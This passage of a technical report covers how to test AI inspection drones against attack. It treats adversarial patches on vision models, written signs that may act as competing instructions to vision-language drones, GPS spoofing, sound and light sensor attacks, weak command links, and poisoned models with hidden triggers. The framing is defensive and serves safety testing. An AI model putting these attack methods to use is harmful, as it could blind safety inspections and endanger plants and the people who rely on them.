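Camera height and angle affected the pattern's success more than light did. When viewed from nearly overhead, the pattern succeeded against SegFormer-B0 in 69% of cases at 19 to 30 metres, 18% at 30 to 40 metres and under 4% above 50 metres. Across all heights, the success rate fell from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. It varied only between 11% and 17% across morning, midday and evening.

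These rates can be converted into recall. If a model's clean recall is $r$ and an attack makes it miss a share $a$ of the objects it would have found, recall falls to $r(1-a)$. The illustrative fall from 0.95 to 0.60 in the hazard analysis corresponds to $a = 0.37$. SegFormer-B0 lost a larger share than this below 30 metres and a smaller share above. An attacker also has to reach each target. If a wall has 5 cracks and a pattern with $a = 0.69$ affects one of them, the expected number of misses rises from 0.25 to about 0.9. This estimate uses an attack rate for cars, so it shows only the size of effect that a crack test should look for.

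### No success in 21 photographs

For their physical test, Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed patterns on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from scaled-down distances. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 clean pictures within the simulated height range, and it still found the vehicle in all 21 with the pattern. The calculation used for defect trials also gives an upper limit on the pattern's true success rate, with 95% confidence:

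$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133$$

This 13.3% limit treats the 21 pairs as independent, but they came from seven camera positions. Counting each position as one trial would raise the limit to about 35%.

The test was also too small to show that printing had weakened the attack. RetinaNet's overall rate in the simulator was 5.1%, and at that rate 21 independent trials would produce no success about a third of the time. The paper estimates that a proper comparison would need around 100 pairs. It also warns against applying the bound to full-size vehicles outdoors. One attack did succeed, in a picture taken from closer than the simulated range.

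Shrestha and colleagues cite two other studies that point to a gap between digital and physical success. One is by Woo and Lee, though their physical data, from 2021, show little gap for roof patterns at 40 metres. The other, by Hartnett and colleagues (2022), tested printed patches against overhead detectors and concluded that the real threat may be lower than earlier work implied.

### Cracks, insulators and hot spots

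None of these experiments attacked a model that finds cracks, damaged insulators or hot spots, so they provide little evidence about inspection tasks. The same kind of attack should work on inspection models, because they are also neural networks, but success rates may differ because a crack can be a line a few pixels wide, while a car is a large object with a familiar outline. The detectors in the September study resisted patterns well, but the study does not show whether a crack detector would.

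*An Adaptive Structural Learning of Deep Belief Network for Image-based Crack Detection* (2021) tested a crack classifier on pictures of bridge decks, walls and pavements, with no attacker involved. Specialists examined the 4% of pictures that the model had apparently misclassified and found that half were mislabelled. Some pictures labelled as free of cracks showed surface irregularities or small cracks. A test team should therefore have an examiner confirm every defect before it calculates recall, or it may blame an attack for a labelling error.

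If a pattern hid an insulator from the vision model on the drone that circles an unmapped transmission tower, the drone would also fail to photograph that insulator up close. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn that such perception errors can spread into planning and control, where few people are watching for them.

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation rather than visible light, so printed colours affect it much less than they affect a colour camera. Results from colour cameras therefore can't replace a thermal test. Reflections of the sun and wet or shiny surfaces already produce false hot and cold spots, and plant operators can start by measuring the resulting errors.

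### Written signs and vision-language drones

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input, so an operator can tell a drone in ordinary words to "inspect the third valve". According to Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, developers of self-driving cars already use such models for planning. The model also processes any writing the camera captures, and may treat a sign as a label for the object beside it or as an instruction that competes with the operator's.

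An attacker would need only a place to put a sign, and might not need the model's weights. None of the aerial experiments above measured this effect. CLIPSeg showed a related weakness in that its output depended heavily on how the operator worded the prompt. With the prompt "a vehicle seen from above", it found no vehicle well enough for the team to test an attack.

Nuclear plants are full of arrows, warnings and maintenance notes, so a harmless sign could cause the same error as a hostile one. A plant considering such a drone should replay the drone's missions in a simulator with ordinary signs, misplaced signs and signs that contradict the operator's instructions. It can then count how often the planned path or the reported condition changes.

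### Whether physical attacks are too fragile to matter

Sceptics can point to consistent evidence that these attacks weaken when the viewing angle or distance changes. Du and colleagues recount that early printed attacks lost strength when researchers photographed them, especially from new angles and distances. In the September study, the success rate fell to zero at steep angles and to almost zero above 50 metres. An insider who can reach a wall could also paint over the crack, which would fool a human examiner as well.

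An attacker has some advantages against an inspection drone that they would not have against a moving car. The wall does not move, the drone flies close to it, and engineers often want the drone to repeat its route so that they can compare pictures. An attacker who knows the route can design a pattern for a few views instead of thousands.

Shrestha and colleagues tested a single printable pattern, designed for all vehicles and views, on 24 pictures that showed two pickups from directly above. It hid the vehicle in 42% of the pictures. When the team designed a separate pattern for each picture, the vehicle disappeared in all 24. The separate patterns also removed 26% of the vehicles' pixels outside the patch, compared with 3% for the general one. The gain from separate patterns is an upper limit, because the team scored each one on the same picture used to design it and did not simulate printing.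 A drone never returns to exactly the same position, so a pattern would still have to tolerate some movement.

Close range matters because it puts more pixels on the target. An object of length $L$ at distance $d$ covers

$$L_{\text{px}} = \frac{fL}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With the same camera, a 53-centimetre insulator at 3.3 metres covers as many pixels as a 4-metre car at 25 metres. The results from low heights, where the simulated attack worked best, are therefore the more relevant ones for close inspection.

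The sceptics' argument that patches are fragile outdoors is fairly strong for a high survey that uses a bounding-box detector, but much weaker for close-ups from fixed waypoints. The repeated route also helps the defender, because a new object on the wall stands out when someone compares the pictures with those from the last flight. A plant can reasonably rate this attack as low-probability in its hazard table because the attacker needs access to the site, but the fragility of patches is not a good enough reason to skip the test.

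### A test plan for the crack survey

The team should assume an attacker who has the model's weights, knows the planned route and can put any printable pattern on surfaces within reach. If the model resists this attacker, it will probably resist weaker ones. The attacker must also know about the defences, because *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that transforming the input images made models much more robust only against attacks that didn't account for the transformations. If the developer has trained the model on attacked images, the team needs new patterns designed against the retrained version.

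Before trusting a result that shows the model resisting an attack, the team should run the same attack on an unprotected model known to be vulnerable. If the attack fails there too, it is probably broken. The team can do most of this work on recorded pictures, then confirm the results with printed patterns on a mock-up wall. It should store the patterns as securely as the model's weights and destroy the prints afterwards, because the patterns might also work against the real drone.

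The team should use flight logs to choose which distances, angles and lighting to test. It could take the shortest, typical and longest distance from the wall, three angles, and three kinds of light (sun, shade and the drone's own lamps), which makes 27 combinations. It should express distance as pixels across the defect, so that the result still applies if the camera changes. An attack result from any viewpoint is meaningful only if the model finds the defect in a clean picture from that viewpoint. In the September study's physical test, a segmentation model located the toy vehicle well enough in only 5 of 24 clean pictures, so its attack rate was undefined.

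Each defect then appears under four conditions, here with invented results for 60 separate cracks at one viewpoint:

| Condition | Cracks found | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean wall | 57 | 0.95 | 0.86–0.98 |
| Stains, glare and fresh paint | 54 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.95 |
| Plain sheet beside the crack | 55 | 0.92 | 0.82–0.96 |
| Optimised pattern of the same size beside the crack | 42 | 0.70 | 0.57–0.80 |

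The sheet and the pattern must leave the crack visible, because hiding it wouldn't test whether the pattern can fool the model. In this example, the pattern makes the model miss 15 more cracks, and the plain sheet accounts for 2 of them. The difference of 13 helps engineers choose a defence, but the plant should judge the survey by all 15, because a missed crack is equally dangerous whatever caused the miss.

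If the plant requires a recall of 0.90, the lower end of the interval has to reach 0.90. Even the clean result's interval starts below that, so the team would need more cracks or a better model before it could draw a conclusion from the attack result. The 27 viewpoints would give 1,620 pictures of only 60 independent cracks. The team should report the worst viewpoint as well as the average, and repeat the test at the worst viewpoint with new cracks, because the worst of 27 results will look bad partly by chance.

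Testing sound concrete under the same conditions gives the false alarm rate. For a navigation network, the team should record the longest run of missed images instead of recall, because the drone drifts during long gaps. Interference with the camera itself, such as dazzling, needs a separate test.

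## Testing sensors, radio links and model updates against attack

An attacker can mislead an inspection drone without touching the wall it photographs. They can distort sensor readings with external signals, interfere with the radio links that carry commands and video, or tamper with the neural network before or after the plant installs it. Testing the crack detector only against printed patterns does not cover any of these attacks.

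### False satellite positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint signals from several satellites. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* that civil signals are unencrypted. A nearby transmitter can therefore imitate them, which is called spoofing. Jamming is easier to notice than spoofing because the receiver usually reports that it has lost its position.

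In June 2012 a University of Texas team tested GNSS spoofing on a small helicopter drone at the White Sands missile range in New Mexico, with government permission (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing*, 2014). A purpose-built research transmitter about 600 metres away made the hovering drone appear to its autopilot to be rising. The autopilot responded by descending, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. The result is relevant to outdoor flights along power lines, but not to indoor flights.

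A smaller error can spoil an inspection without endangering the drone. The software places a defect at

$$q = p + d\,u$$

where $p$ is the drone's estimated position, $d$ the distance to the wall and $u$ the direction in which the camera points. A false shift in $p$ moves the recorded defect by the same amount. Suppose the plant's records divide a wall into panels of width $s$ and the cracks are spread evenly. A sideways shift $e$, smaller than $s$, then puts a share $e/s$ of the cracks in the wrong panel. With 2-metre panels, a shift of half a metre misplaces one crack in four.

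If a false position signal makes the drone record a crack on the wrong panel, a worker sent there may find sound concrete and close the report. At the next survey, the old crack will seem to have disappeared and a new one to have opened next to it, so engineers can't tell how fast the real crack is growing. False time signals can have the same effect. If the drone flies at 2 metres per second and the software matches pictures to positions by their timestamps, a half-second mismatch shifts the recorded position of every defect by a metre.

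A team can measure this weakness without transmitting anything by adding a known offset to the positions in a recorded flight, running the mapping software again and counting the defects it assigns to a different panel. If the software also matches the pictures to landmarks on the building, the count should stay low.

Flight logs can reveal cruder interference. Tech Jacks Solutions' *SCC-GOV-2026-0009* (2026), a security vendor's bulletin, recommends checking the quality of the satellite fix, the number of satellites, the status of the position filter and the strength of the control link. A sudden loss of satellites or precision suggests jamming, but a carefully forged signal might leave all these values normal. The drone should also log the difference between each satellite fix and the position its filter predicted from the IMU.

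### Sound, light and electromagnetic interference

The gyroscope in a small drone measures how fast the drone is turning from the sideways movement of a tiny vibrating mass. Sound at the mass's resonant frequency can shake it and produce a false reading. Bulusu describes how the false rotation enters the estimate of the drone's attitude, so that the controller corrects a tilt that does not exist and destabilises the aircraft.

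Even a small false rotation matters if nothing corrects it. A constant error $b$ in the rotation rate tilts the estimated attitude by $bt$ after $t$ seconds. The filter then mistakes part of gravity for sideways acceleration, and the position error grows as

$$\Delta p \approx \tfrac{1}{6}\,g\,b\,t^3$$

A gyroscope error of 0.01 radians per second, or about half a degree per second, makes the position estimate wrong by 2 centimetres after one second and 2 metres after five. Frequent position corrections from the drone's camera would limit this growth, but sound strong enough to overwhelm the gyroscope can bring down the drone before the position error matters.

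Son, Shin and colleagues (2015) showed in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* that sound can disrupt a drone's gyroscope. They tested 15 gyroscope models with a consumer-grade speaker and found resonant frequencies in seven. They then attached a speaker to each of two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes, about 10 centimetres from the sensor. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, while the other kept flying. The team calculated that a far more powerful sound source could work from tens of metres away, but did not demonstrate an attack at that distance. Because vulnerability varied so much between sensors, a plant has reason to test its own model of drone.

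Light can mislead an optical-flow sensor, a small downward camera that measures how fast the ground moves past. In *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016) used projected light to make drones move sideways. The attacker had to light the ground beneath the drone but had no access to the drone itself. If a pattern crosses the floor at 0.2 metres per second, the sensor can register it as the drone drifting the other way at the same speed. If the flight controller corrects for this apparent drift, the drone moves 2 metres in ten seconds, which is enough to hit a pipe in a cramped room. Drones that navigate by lidar are less exposed to this effect.

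Electromagnetic interference can induce currents in a drone's wiring and corrupt sensor readings before they reach the flight controller. It can come from ordinary equipment as well as from attackers. For example, strong currents in power lines disturb a drone's compass, so a grid operator can start testing by comparing compass readings taken near an energised line with readings taken far from it.

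Tests that need real interference must comply with radio law. The United States bans the use of jammers, and most other countries restrict both jamming and false navigation signals. Connecting a signal simulator to the receiver by cable avoids broadcasting. A shielded room keeps most radio energy inside, but the team should still check with the national radio regulator before transmitting there. To test the effects of sound, an acoustic laboratory can fix a drone to a bench, remove its propellers, and expose it to recordings of the plant's machinery and then to a wider range of tones. Rotation in the gyroscope log would then be direct evidence of the fault.

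### What an open command link exposes

Many drones exchange messages with their ground stations through MAVLink, an open communication protocol. By default, these messages are unencrypted and carry no proof of who sent them, according to *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, a guide for PX4, a widely used open-source flight controller program. PX4's developers chose this default to make development and testing easier, and expect the manufacturer to secure the finished drone.

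In March 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that anyone who can reach an unsecured PX4 link could run commands on the flight controller. CISA's advisory, *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), rates the weakness 9.8 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), gives it 9.3 on a newer scale. The scores reflect how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, but not how often anyone attempts one.

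An open link to an inspection drone exposes the aircraft, its route, its flight settings and the files stored on its flight controller. An intruder could change the route slightly so that the survey misses part of a wall. Installing the newest software does not close the link by itself, because PX4's guide for version 1.17 still describes unauthenticated messages as the default. A buyer should therefore ask the drone's supplier what protection it has switched on.

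Video needs separate attention. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that drones often transmit video unencrypted. At a nuclear plant, an eavesdropper might obtain safeguards information by intercepting the feed. On a piloted flight, someone who could replace the video could mislead the pilot into steering the drone wrongly, even if the commands were secure.

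### Signing, encryption and separate networks

The broadest remedy is to encrypt and authenticate the whole radio link, which protects video as well as commands if both use it. PX4 also provides message signing, in which the sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code for each message and the receiver rejects any message whose code does not match. Signing does not hide the contents, so an eavesdropper can still read telemetry and commands.

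The part of a MAVLink signature that an attacker would have to guess is 48 bits long. At 1,000 random guesses a second, it would take an average of about 9,000 years to hit a valid code:

$$\frac{2^{48}}{1000 \times 3.15\times10^{7}} \approx 8{,}900 \text{ years}$$

Attackers are much more likely to steal the key. PX4 stores it on the flight controller's memory card, and every ground station that commands the drone needs a copy, so signed commands from a stolen maintenance laptop would look genuine. The operator also has to set the key before the drone first uses an untrusted link, because without a key the flight controller cannot tell the owner's commands from anyone else's.

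"Signing enabled" can mean different things on different drones. PX4's current guide says that signing covers USB connections too, whereas ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing*, the manual for another common flight controller program, says that USB connections are exempt. PX4 also accepts a few safety messages without signatures, but its documents differ on which ones. The hardening guide lists air-traffic and collision warnings as exempt on all links, while PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* exempts them only on links set up for a traffic receiver. A tester therefore has to check the version on the actual drone.

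Sources also disagree about how well developers have tested the signing software. The *Drone Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software-security organisation, describes PX4's and ArduPilot's MAVLink security features as thoroughly tested. PX4's developers caution that reviewers audited the protocol when it was drafted, but not PX4's implementation of it. The developers' account seems safer to rely on, and it gives plants a reason to use an encrypted link as well where they can.

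Network separation limits the damage if these protections fail. CISA advises operators to keep drone control equipment off the internet, put it behind a firewall and isolate it from business networks. It also advises them to study the effects of a protective measure before introducing it. For example, if a site loses every copy of a PX4 signing key, someone has to reach the drone physically to restore control. The team should therefore check that a spare ground station has the right key before sending a drone into a room nobody can enter.

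Testers can check the command link on a drone they own, or have written permission to test, with its propellers removed and its radio confined to a cable or shielded room. The flight controller should reject unsigned commands, commands signed with the wrong key and old signed commands replayed after a restart. OWASP recommends keeping the signing timestamps across restarts so that the controller can detect these replayed commands. The team should also disconnect the link during a simulated flight and record what the drone does.

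Useful log entries include rejected messages, changes to settings, route uploads and the network address behind each command. A command from an address that does not belong to a known ground station is worth investigating, even if the drone ignored it. Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), a security company's guide to the PX4 weakness, covers both detection and hardening.

### Recent weaknesses in consumer drones

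In August 2026, official vulnerability databases published a group of weaknesses in drones made by the Chinese company DJI. NVD's *CVE-2026-78306* describes a Bluetooth interface that accepts commands without authentication, so someone within range could gain access to flight control or cut off the operator's control, video and telemetry. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-77812*, the drones also send Wi-Fi credentials over Bluetooth without encryption.

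Other weaknesses affect the inspection record. Anyone on the drone's internal network can access stored photographs and videos, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-78255*, and can also prevent the operator from retrieving them, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-78321*. *CVE-2026-78251* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cyber security institute, describes how an intruder can fill the drone's storage and stop it from writing flight records. A gap in the log may therefore be evidence of an attack. A second copy of the log, sent to the ground during the flight, would survive such an attack.

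The named models include the Neo, Flip and Air 3, which are small consumer drones. The records don't show that DJI's industrial inspection models have the same weaknesses. Each record lists the affected firmware versions, so an operator can check its fleet and update it. Until then, the operator can avoid transferring pictures wirelessly and keep other people out of radio range. CISA's *Release Cybersecurity Guidance on Chinese-Manufactured UAS for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* raises a separate concern, that Chinese law gives the government access to data held by Chinese companies.

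### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Secure links can still deliver a bad model. The simplest form of poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which an ordinary recall test should reveal. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find because the model gives the right answer on normal pictures but a wrong answer chosen by the attacker when a particular mark appears.

In *FIRA* (USENIX Security 2026), Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues measured both effects in simulated drones whose networks kept learning from new camera pictures during flight. In the obstacle-avoidance task, a distance sensor labelled each picture as clear or blocked. The researchers put marks on objects below the flight path, where the camera captured them but the sensor still reported a clear path. The network learned to treat the marks as a sign that the way was clear.

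The table shows results for the complete networks before and after poisoning, on one version of the flight controller. "Trigger success" is the share of pictures with the mark that the network misclassified as the attacker intended.

| Simulated task | Accuracy on clean pictures, before | After | Trigger success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a landing pad | 99% | 84% | 0% | 82% |
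| Avoiding obstacles | 98% | 93% | 3% | 61% |
| Recognising a location | 99% | 75% | 0% | 56% |
| Following a target | 100% | 100% | 6% | 96% |

Comparing the old and new models on clean pictures would give some warning in the first three tasks, but it would miss the poisoned target-following model, which still scored 100%. The "old against new" comparison in the crack survey's hazard table is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

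The plant can also sample the training pictures. If an attacker has altered a share $q$ of them, a reviewer who checks $n$ random pictures has a chance of

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

of seeing at least one. With 1% of the pictures altered, checking 300 gives a 95% chance. With 0.1% altered, it takes about 3,000. The reviewer also has to recognise the tampering, and a small mark in the corner of a correctly labelled picture may look like ordinary dirt.

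Checking a sample of the training pictures is often impossible for a third-party model, because developers commonly start from a model that another organisation trained on pictures they have never seen. A digital signature shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but a supplier can unknowingly sign a poisoned model. The plant can ask for a record of the training data and test the model on pictures that contain the site's own signs, stickers and paint marks. It can also run software that searches the model for hidden triggers, although a clean result would not prove there are none.

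The strongest precaution against poisoning in flight is to retrain the model only after landing, so engineers can check the labels first. Conditions inside a plant change slowly enough that this delay should rarely matter.

A team can test its own defences against poisoned models on an isolated computer. One person adds a harmless trigger to a copy of the training data and trains a test model on it. Colleagues who don't know the trigger then apply the normal acceptance checks. If they approve the model, the checks need improving. The team should delete the model afterwards.

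For each model release, the plant should record the training data version, the person who approved the release and the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does. The drone should log the hash of the model it loads before every take-off. A mismatch between the logged and recorded hashes reveals that the file was swapped or altered. If training pictures turn out to have been tampered with, the data version helps engineers find every model trained on them.

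### Finding the cause of a crash

If a drone crashes where nobody can recover it, investigators have only the data it sent to the ground. Huang and colleagues designed FIRA for this situation. Before the flight, FIRA maps how data pass between the flight software's modules and the neural network. During the flight, the drone sends selected telemetry and the parts of the network that contribute most to its decisions. After a crash, FIRA traces the abnormal motor command back through the messages that led to it, and rebuilds an approximate copy of the network to check for poisoning.

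The link is too slow for the drone to send the whole network. One layer alone has 960 groups of neurons and would take 44 megabits per update, or about nine seconds on the fastest link considered. According to the paper, 5% of the groups were enough to detect poisoning. Its case study used 50 groups, about 5%, but the main results start at 70, or 7%. At the stated file sizes, sending 70 groups over the slowest link would take about half a minute, but the paper gives an average of 1.8 seconds. The difference matters if a model changes shortly before a crash.

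FIRA correctly attributed 46 of 48 simulated crashes (95.8%). In one failure, it found some poisoned categories but missed the one that caused the crash. The other failure came from sending more data. FIRA detected the poisoning with about 70 groups and with about 140, but not with about 104, because the extra healthy neurons masked the poisoned ones.

The 48 cases combine four tasks, four versions of flight controller software and three link speeds, so they are not 48 independent kinds of accident. All of them also involved a poisoned model. A method that blamed the model for every crash would have scored 100%, and the experiment does not show how often FIRA would accuse a healthy one. Suppose that poisoning causes 1 in 100 crashes and FIRA wrongly blames the model in 5% of the others. The chance that an accusation is correct would then be

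$$\frac{0.958 \times 0.01}{0.958 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 16\%$$

The 1% and 5% figures are invented, but they show why investigators need trials on crashes caused by wind, dead batteries and broken motors before relying on the result.

Huang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks that process camera images, and only in simulation. They also assumed a secure radio link, which a drone with PX4's default settings does not have. FIRA starts its search from abnormal motor behaviour, so it would have no starting point for tracing a poisoned crack detector on an inspection drone that flies normally. Engineers would need the stored pictures and the exact model file to find out why the detector did not report the cracks.

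### Documented incidents

The spoofing, sound and light experiments were demonstrations under controlled conditions. In March 2026, CISA knew of no public exploitation of the PX4 weakness, and OffSeq's vulnerability tracker entry, *CVE-2026-1579*, still listed none on 30 October. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks have occurred, because an operator may mistake an attack for a radio fault or keep it private.

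Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues begin their survey with three incidents involving military drones. In 2012 a drone crashed into its control vehicle in South Korea and killed one person. Investigators considered North Korean interference with GPS as a possible cause. The survey attributes the capture of a US RQ-170 drone to jamming and spoofing, but that explanation rests largely on Iranian claims. In 2011 a computer virus recorded the keystrokes of American drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base.

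In a fourth, civil case, 46 drones fell during a light show over Hong Kong's harbour in October 2018, and the Hong Kong Tourism Board blamed deliberate jamming of satellite signals. This was not an inspection flight, and a single case can't show how often civil drones are attacked. The virus at Creech may be a more useful precedent for inspection sites. It spread on removable drives between networks that were supposed to be separate, and many inspection teams carry their pictures from the drone to the office on a memory card.

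## Testing the hardware against bit flips, power faults and radiation

A drone's vision model can change in the computer's memory after the approved file has passed its checks, and the hash logged before take-off would still match. An energetic particle, failing memory or a disturbed power supply can cause such a change. A team that relies on a drone to find cracks therefore needs to test how its networks behave when the hardware computes wrongly. In radiation areas, it also needs to know how long the cameras and computers will last.

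### One flipped bit in one weight

Developers usually train networks with weights in 32-bit floating-point format, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign $s$, eight hold the exponent $e$ and 23 hold the mantissa $m$, which gives the number's digits. The weight is

$$w = (-1)^s\left(1+\frac{m}{2^{23}}\right)2^{\,e-127}$$

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a weight of 0.15625, or $1.25 \times 2^{-3}$. Its stored exponent is 124, or 01111100 in binary. The table shows what happens if one of its bits flips.

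| Flipped bit | New weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.156250015 | Almost none |
| Sign bit | −0.15625 | The weight pushes the other way |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.3125 | The weight doubles |
| Second-highest exponent bit | About $8.5 \times 10^{-21}$ | The weight practically disappears |
| Highest exponent bit | About $5.3 \times 10^{37}$ | The weight swamps everything else in the sum |

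A network usually still works after losing one weight among millions, but not with a weight of $10^{37}$. For a weight between 1 and 2, flipping the highest exponent bit is even worse. It sets every exponent bit to one, which the format reserves for infinity and "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an invalid result. Any sum that includes a NaN is also a NaN.

A NaN can be hard to notice in an inspection because comparing it with a threshold normally returns false. If a fault turned every score into NaN, a detector that flags scores above 0.5 would flag nothing, just as it would for an undamaged wall.

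Developers often convert weights to 8-bit integers so that a network runs faster on a small computer. If the integers from −127 to 127 represent weights from −1 to 1, the example weight becomes 20. The worst single bit flip turns it into −108, or a weight of −0.85. The error is large, but the new value stays within the normal range of weights, and integers have no bit pattern for infinity or NaN.

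### How an injection campaign works

Engineers measure the effect of bit flips by causing them on purpose. They first run the fault-free network on a set of pictures and save the results. Then they flip a random bit in a randomly chosen weight, run the same pictures again and compare the results. They restore the bit and repeat this thousands of times.

*Safe-NEureka* (2026), a study of an AI chip for satellites, sorts the outcomes of a fault into four groups: the fault has no effect, the chip detects and corrects it, the chip hangs until someone resets it, or the chip produces an incorrect result. The researchers simulated 100,000 faults in each scenario, one at a time. For a crack survey, an incorrect result with no alarm (silent data corruption) is usually worse than a hang, because a frozen computer is easy to notice.

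No team can test every bit of a large network, so it needs to decide how many flips are enough. If there are $N$ possible faults, the usual sample size is

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

where $e$ is now the acceptable margin of error, $t$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence and $p$ is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. Teams that don't know $p$ set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. With a margin of 2.5 percentage points, $n$ levels off at about 1,537 however large the network is.

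That margin applies only to the whole group of bits the team sampled from. If a team spreads 1,550 flips over 12 bit positions, each position gets about 129, and the margin for a single position grows to almost 9 points. A team can therefore measure a layer's average sensitivity well but only roughly estimate the sensitivity of its most dangerous bit position.

### Upsets in a segmentation network

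*Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, December 2024) reports injecting 155,000 single-bit faults into networks that label every pixel of a road scene. The main network has 31 million parameters. A crack detector can use the same kind of network, but these networks labelled road, markings, vegetation, sky and other objects. The team compared each faulty result with the fault-free one on ten test images.

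A trial round with 150 faults per layer showed that flips in the lower bits had little effect, so the team concentrated on the 12 highest bit positions. Only 37.5% of random flips would hit one of these positions, so the measured error rates are higher than random flips would produce.

Flips in the highest exponent bit were the most dangerous. The most sensitive parameters were the scaling factors in batch normalisation, a step that keeps a network's internal values in a convenient range. Many of these factors lie between 1 and 2, where flipping the highest exponent bit could produce a NaN ("not a number") that spread through the whole output.

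In the last layer, the network adds a fixed number, called a bias, to each class's score. If the highest exponent bit of a bias flips, a positive bias becomes so large that the network assigns every pixel to that class, while a negative one becomes so low that the network assigns no pixels to it. The researchers calculated from the biases and class sizes that such a flip would change the predicted class of 37% of pixels on average, and when they injected these flips, the average was 34%.

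The average error rate can be low even when the model stops detecting an entire class, which would matter a great deal in an inspection. One class with a negative bias covered 4.4% of the pixels, so losing it from every picture would give an error rate of only 4.4%. If cracks covered 1% of a wall and the model lost the "crack" class, the error rate would be 1% and recall for cracks would be zero. A team testing an inspection model should therefore measure recall after each flip, as well as the share of changed pixels.

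Compression made the network more or less vulnerable to bit flips, depending on the method. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues pruned the least useful parts of the network, which cut the number of parameters by 99% with almost no loss of accuracy. The pruned network was more fragile because most of the remaining parameters mattered. Converting the weights to 8-bit integers made both the pruned and unpruned networks sturdier, but the biases stayed at 32 bits and became the weak point. Flipping the sign bit of a bias in the last layer changed 88% of pixels on average, even in the unpruned integer network.

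A smaller network also gives particles fewer bits to hit. The expected rate of harmful upsets is

$$\lambda_h = \phi\,M\,h$$

where $\phi$ is the upset rate per megabit, $M$ the memory that the network occupies and $h$ the share of upsets that do harm. The pruned network is 100 times smaller, so a random upset would have to be 100 times as likely to do harm before pruning increased the overall risk.

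Developers often merge batch normalisation into the neighbouring layers before installing a network. In this study, merging removed the most sensitive parameters but made errors more frequent in the biases of some merged layers. A supplier's results for the original network may therefore not apply to the version on the drone, so the team should test the file that the drone loads.

### How often chance flips a bit

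Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues use 20 upsets per megabit per billion hours as a typical rate for recent programmable chips. The unpruned 8-bit network occupies about 240 megabits, so it would have about five upsets per million hours. A drone that flies 500 hours a year would have one about every 400 years. Other kinds of memory can have much higher rates, so a plant should ask for the rate for its own drone's computer.

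If the supplier flips 3,000 random bits in the installed network, one at a time, and recall never falls below the plant's requirement, then fewer than 0.1% of single-bit flips are harmful, with 95% confidence. That implies fewer than five harmful upsets per billion flight hours, so random upsets in the weights would hardly affect an ordinary survey of a wall or power line.

Besides ordinary background radiation, bit flips can come from failing memory, which can flip many bits at once. Running memory at a low voltage to save power also makes flips more likely. Errors can accumulate if the computer runs for a long time without reloading the model. *SPINE* (2026) tests for this by repeatedly adding flips to an integer network and using wrong predictions to set the limit on flips. It changes the compiled program that runs on the target processor, so the test is closer to the installed system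 than a test on an office computer's copy of the network. Reloading a verified copy of the model before each flight, as in the crack survey's hazard table, removes accumulated errors in the weights.

### Flips that an attacker chooses

An attacker who can choose which bit to flip does far more damage than random bit flips. Hong and colleagues studied 19 image classifiers and estimated that 40–50% of the parameters each contain a bit that could cut accuracy by more than 10% if flipped. In most of the models, at least one parameter had a bit that could cut accuracy by more than 90%.

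If each vulnerable parameter has one dangerous bit out of 32, a random flip has, by these figures, about a 1.4% chance of hitting a dangerous bit, rather than 50%. Fifty random flips would then have about an even chance of hitting at least one. An attacker who has the weights could find a dangerous bit in advance and would need only a single flip.

Hong and colleagues also examined Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses memory in a particular pattern to disturb neighbouring memory cells. They simulated a cloud service in which the attacker's program ran on the same physical machine as the victim's network. On a drone, the attacker would first have to run a program on the companion computer. An attacker with that access might be able to replace the model file directly, although a check of the stored file would not detect a bit flip in memory.

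Integer weights protect less against an attacker than against random bit flips. Hong and colleagues found that using integer weights reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 50% to 1–2% in small models that recognise handwritten digits. But Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite an attack that made an 8-bit image classifier malfunction by flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million.

In a moving vehicle, the effect of a bit flip also depends on when it happens. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for the weights and moments at which a flip would most endanger a car. Their search found 29.56 times as many hazardous faults as the strongest existing method. A test campaign that chooses faults poorly can therefore miss most of the dangerous cases, although the ratio does not measure how often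 such faults occur. For a drone, the dangerous moments probably include the closest approach to a wire.

### Injecting faults into a whole simulated drone

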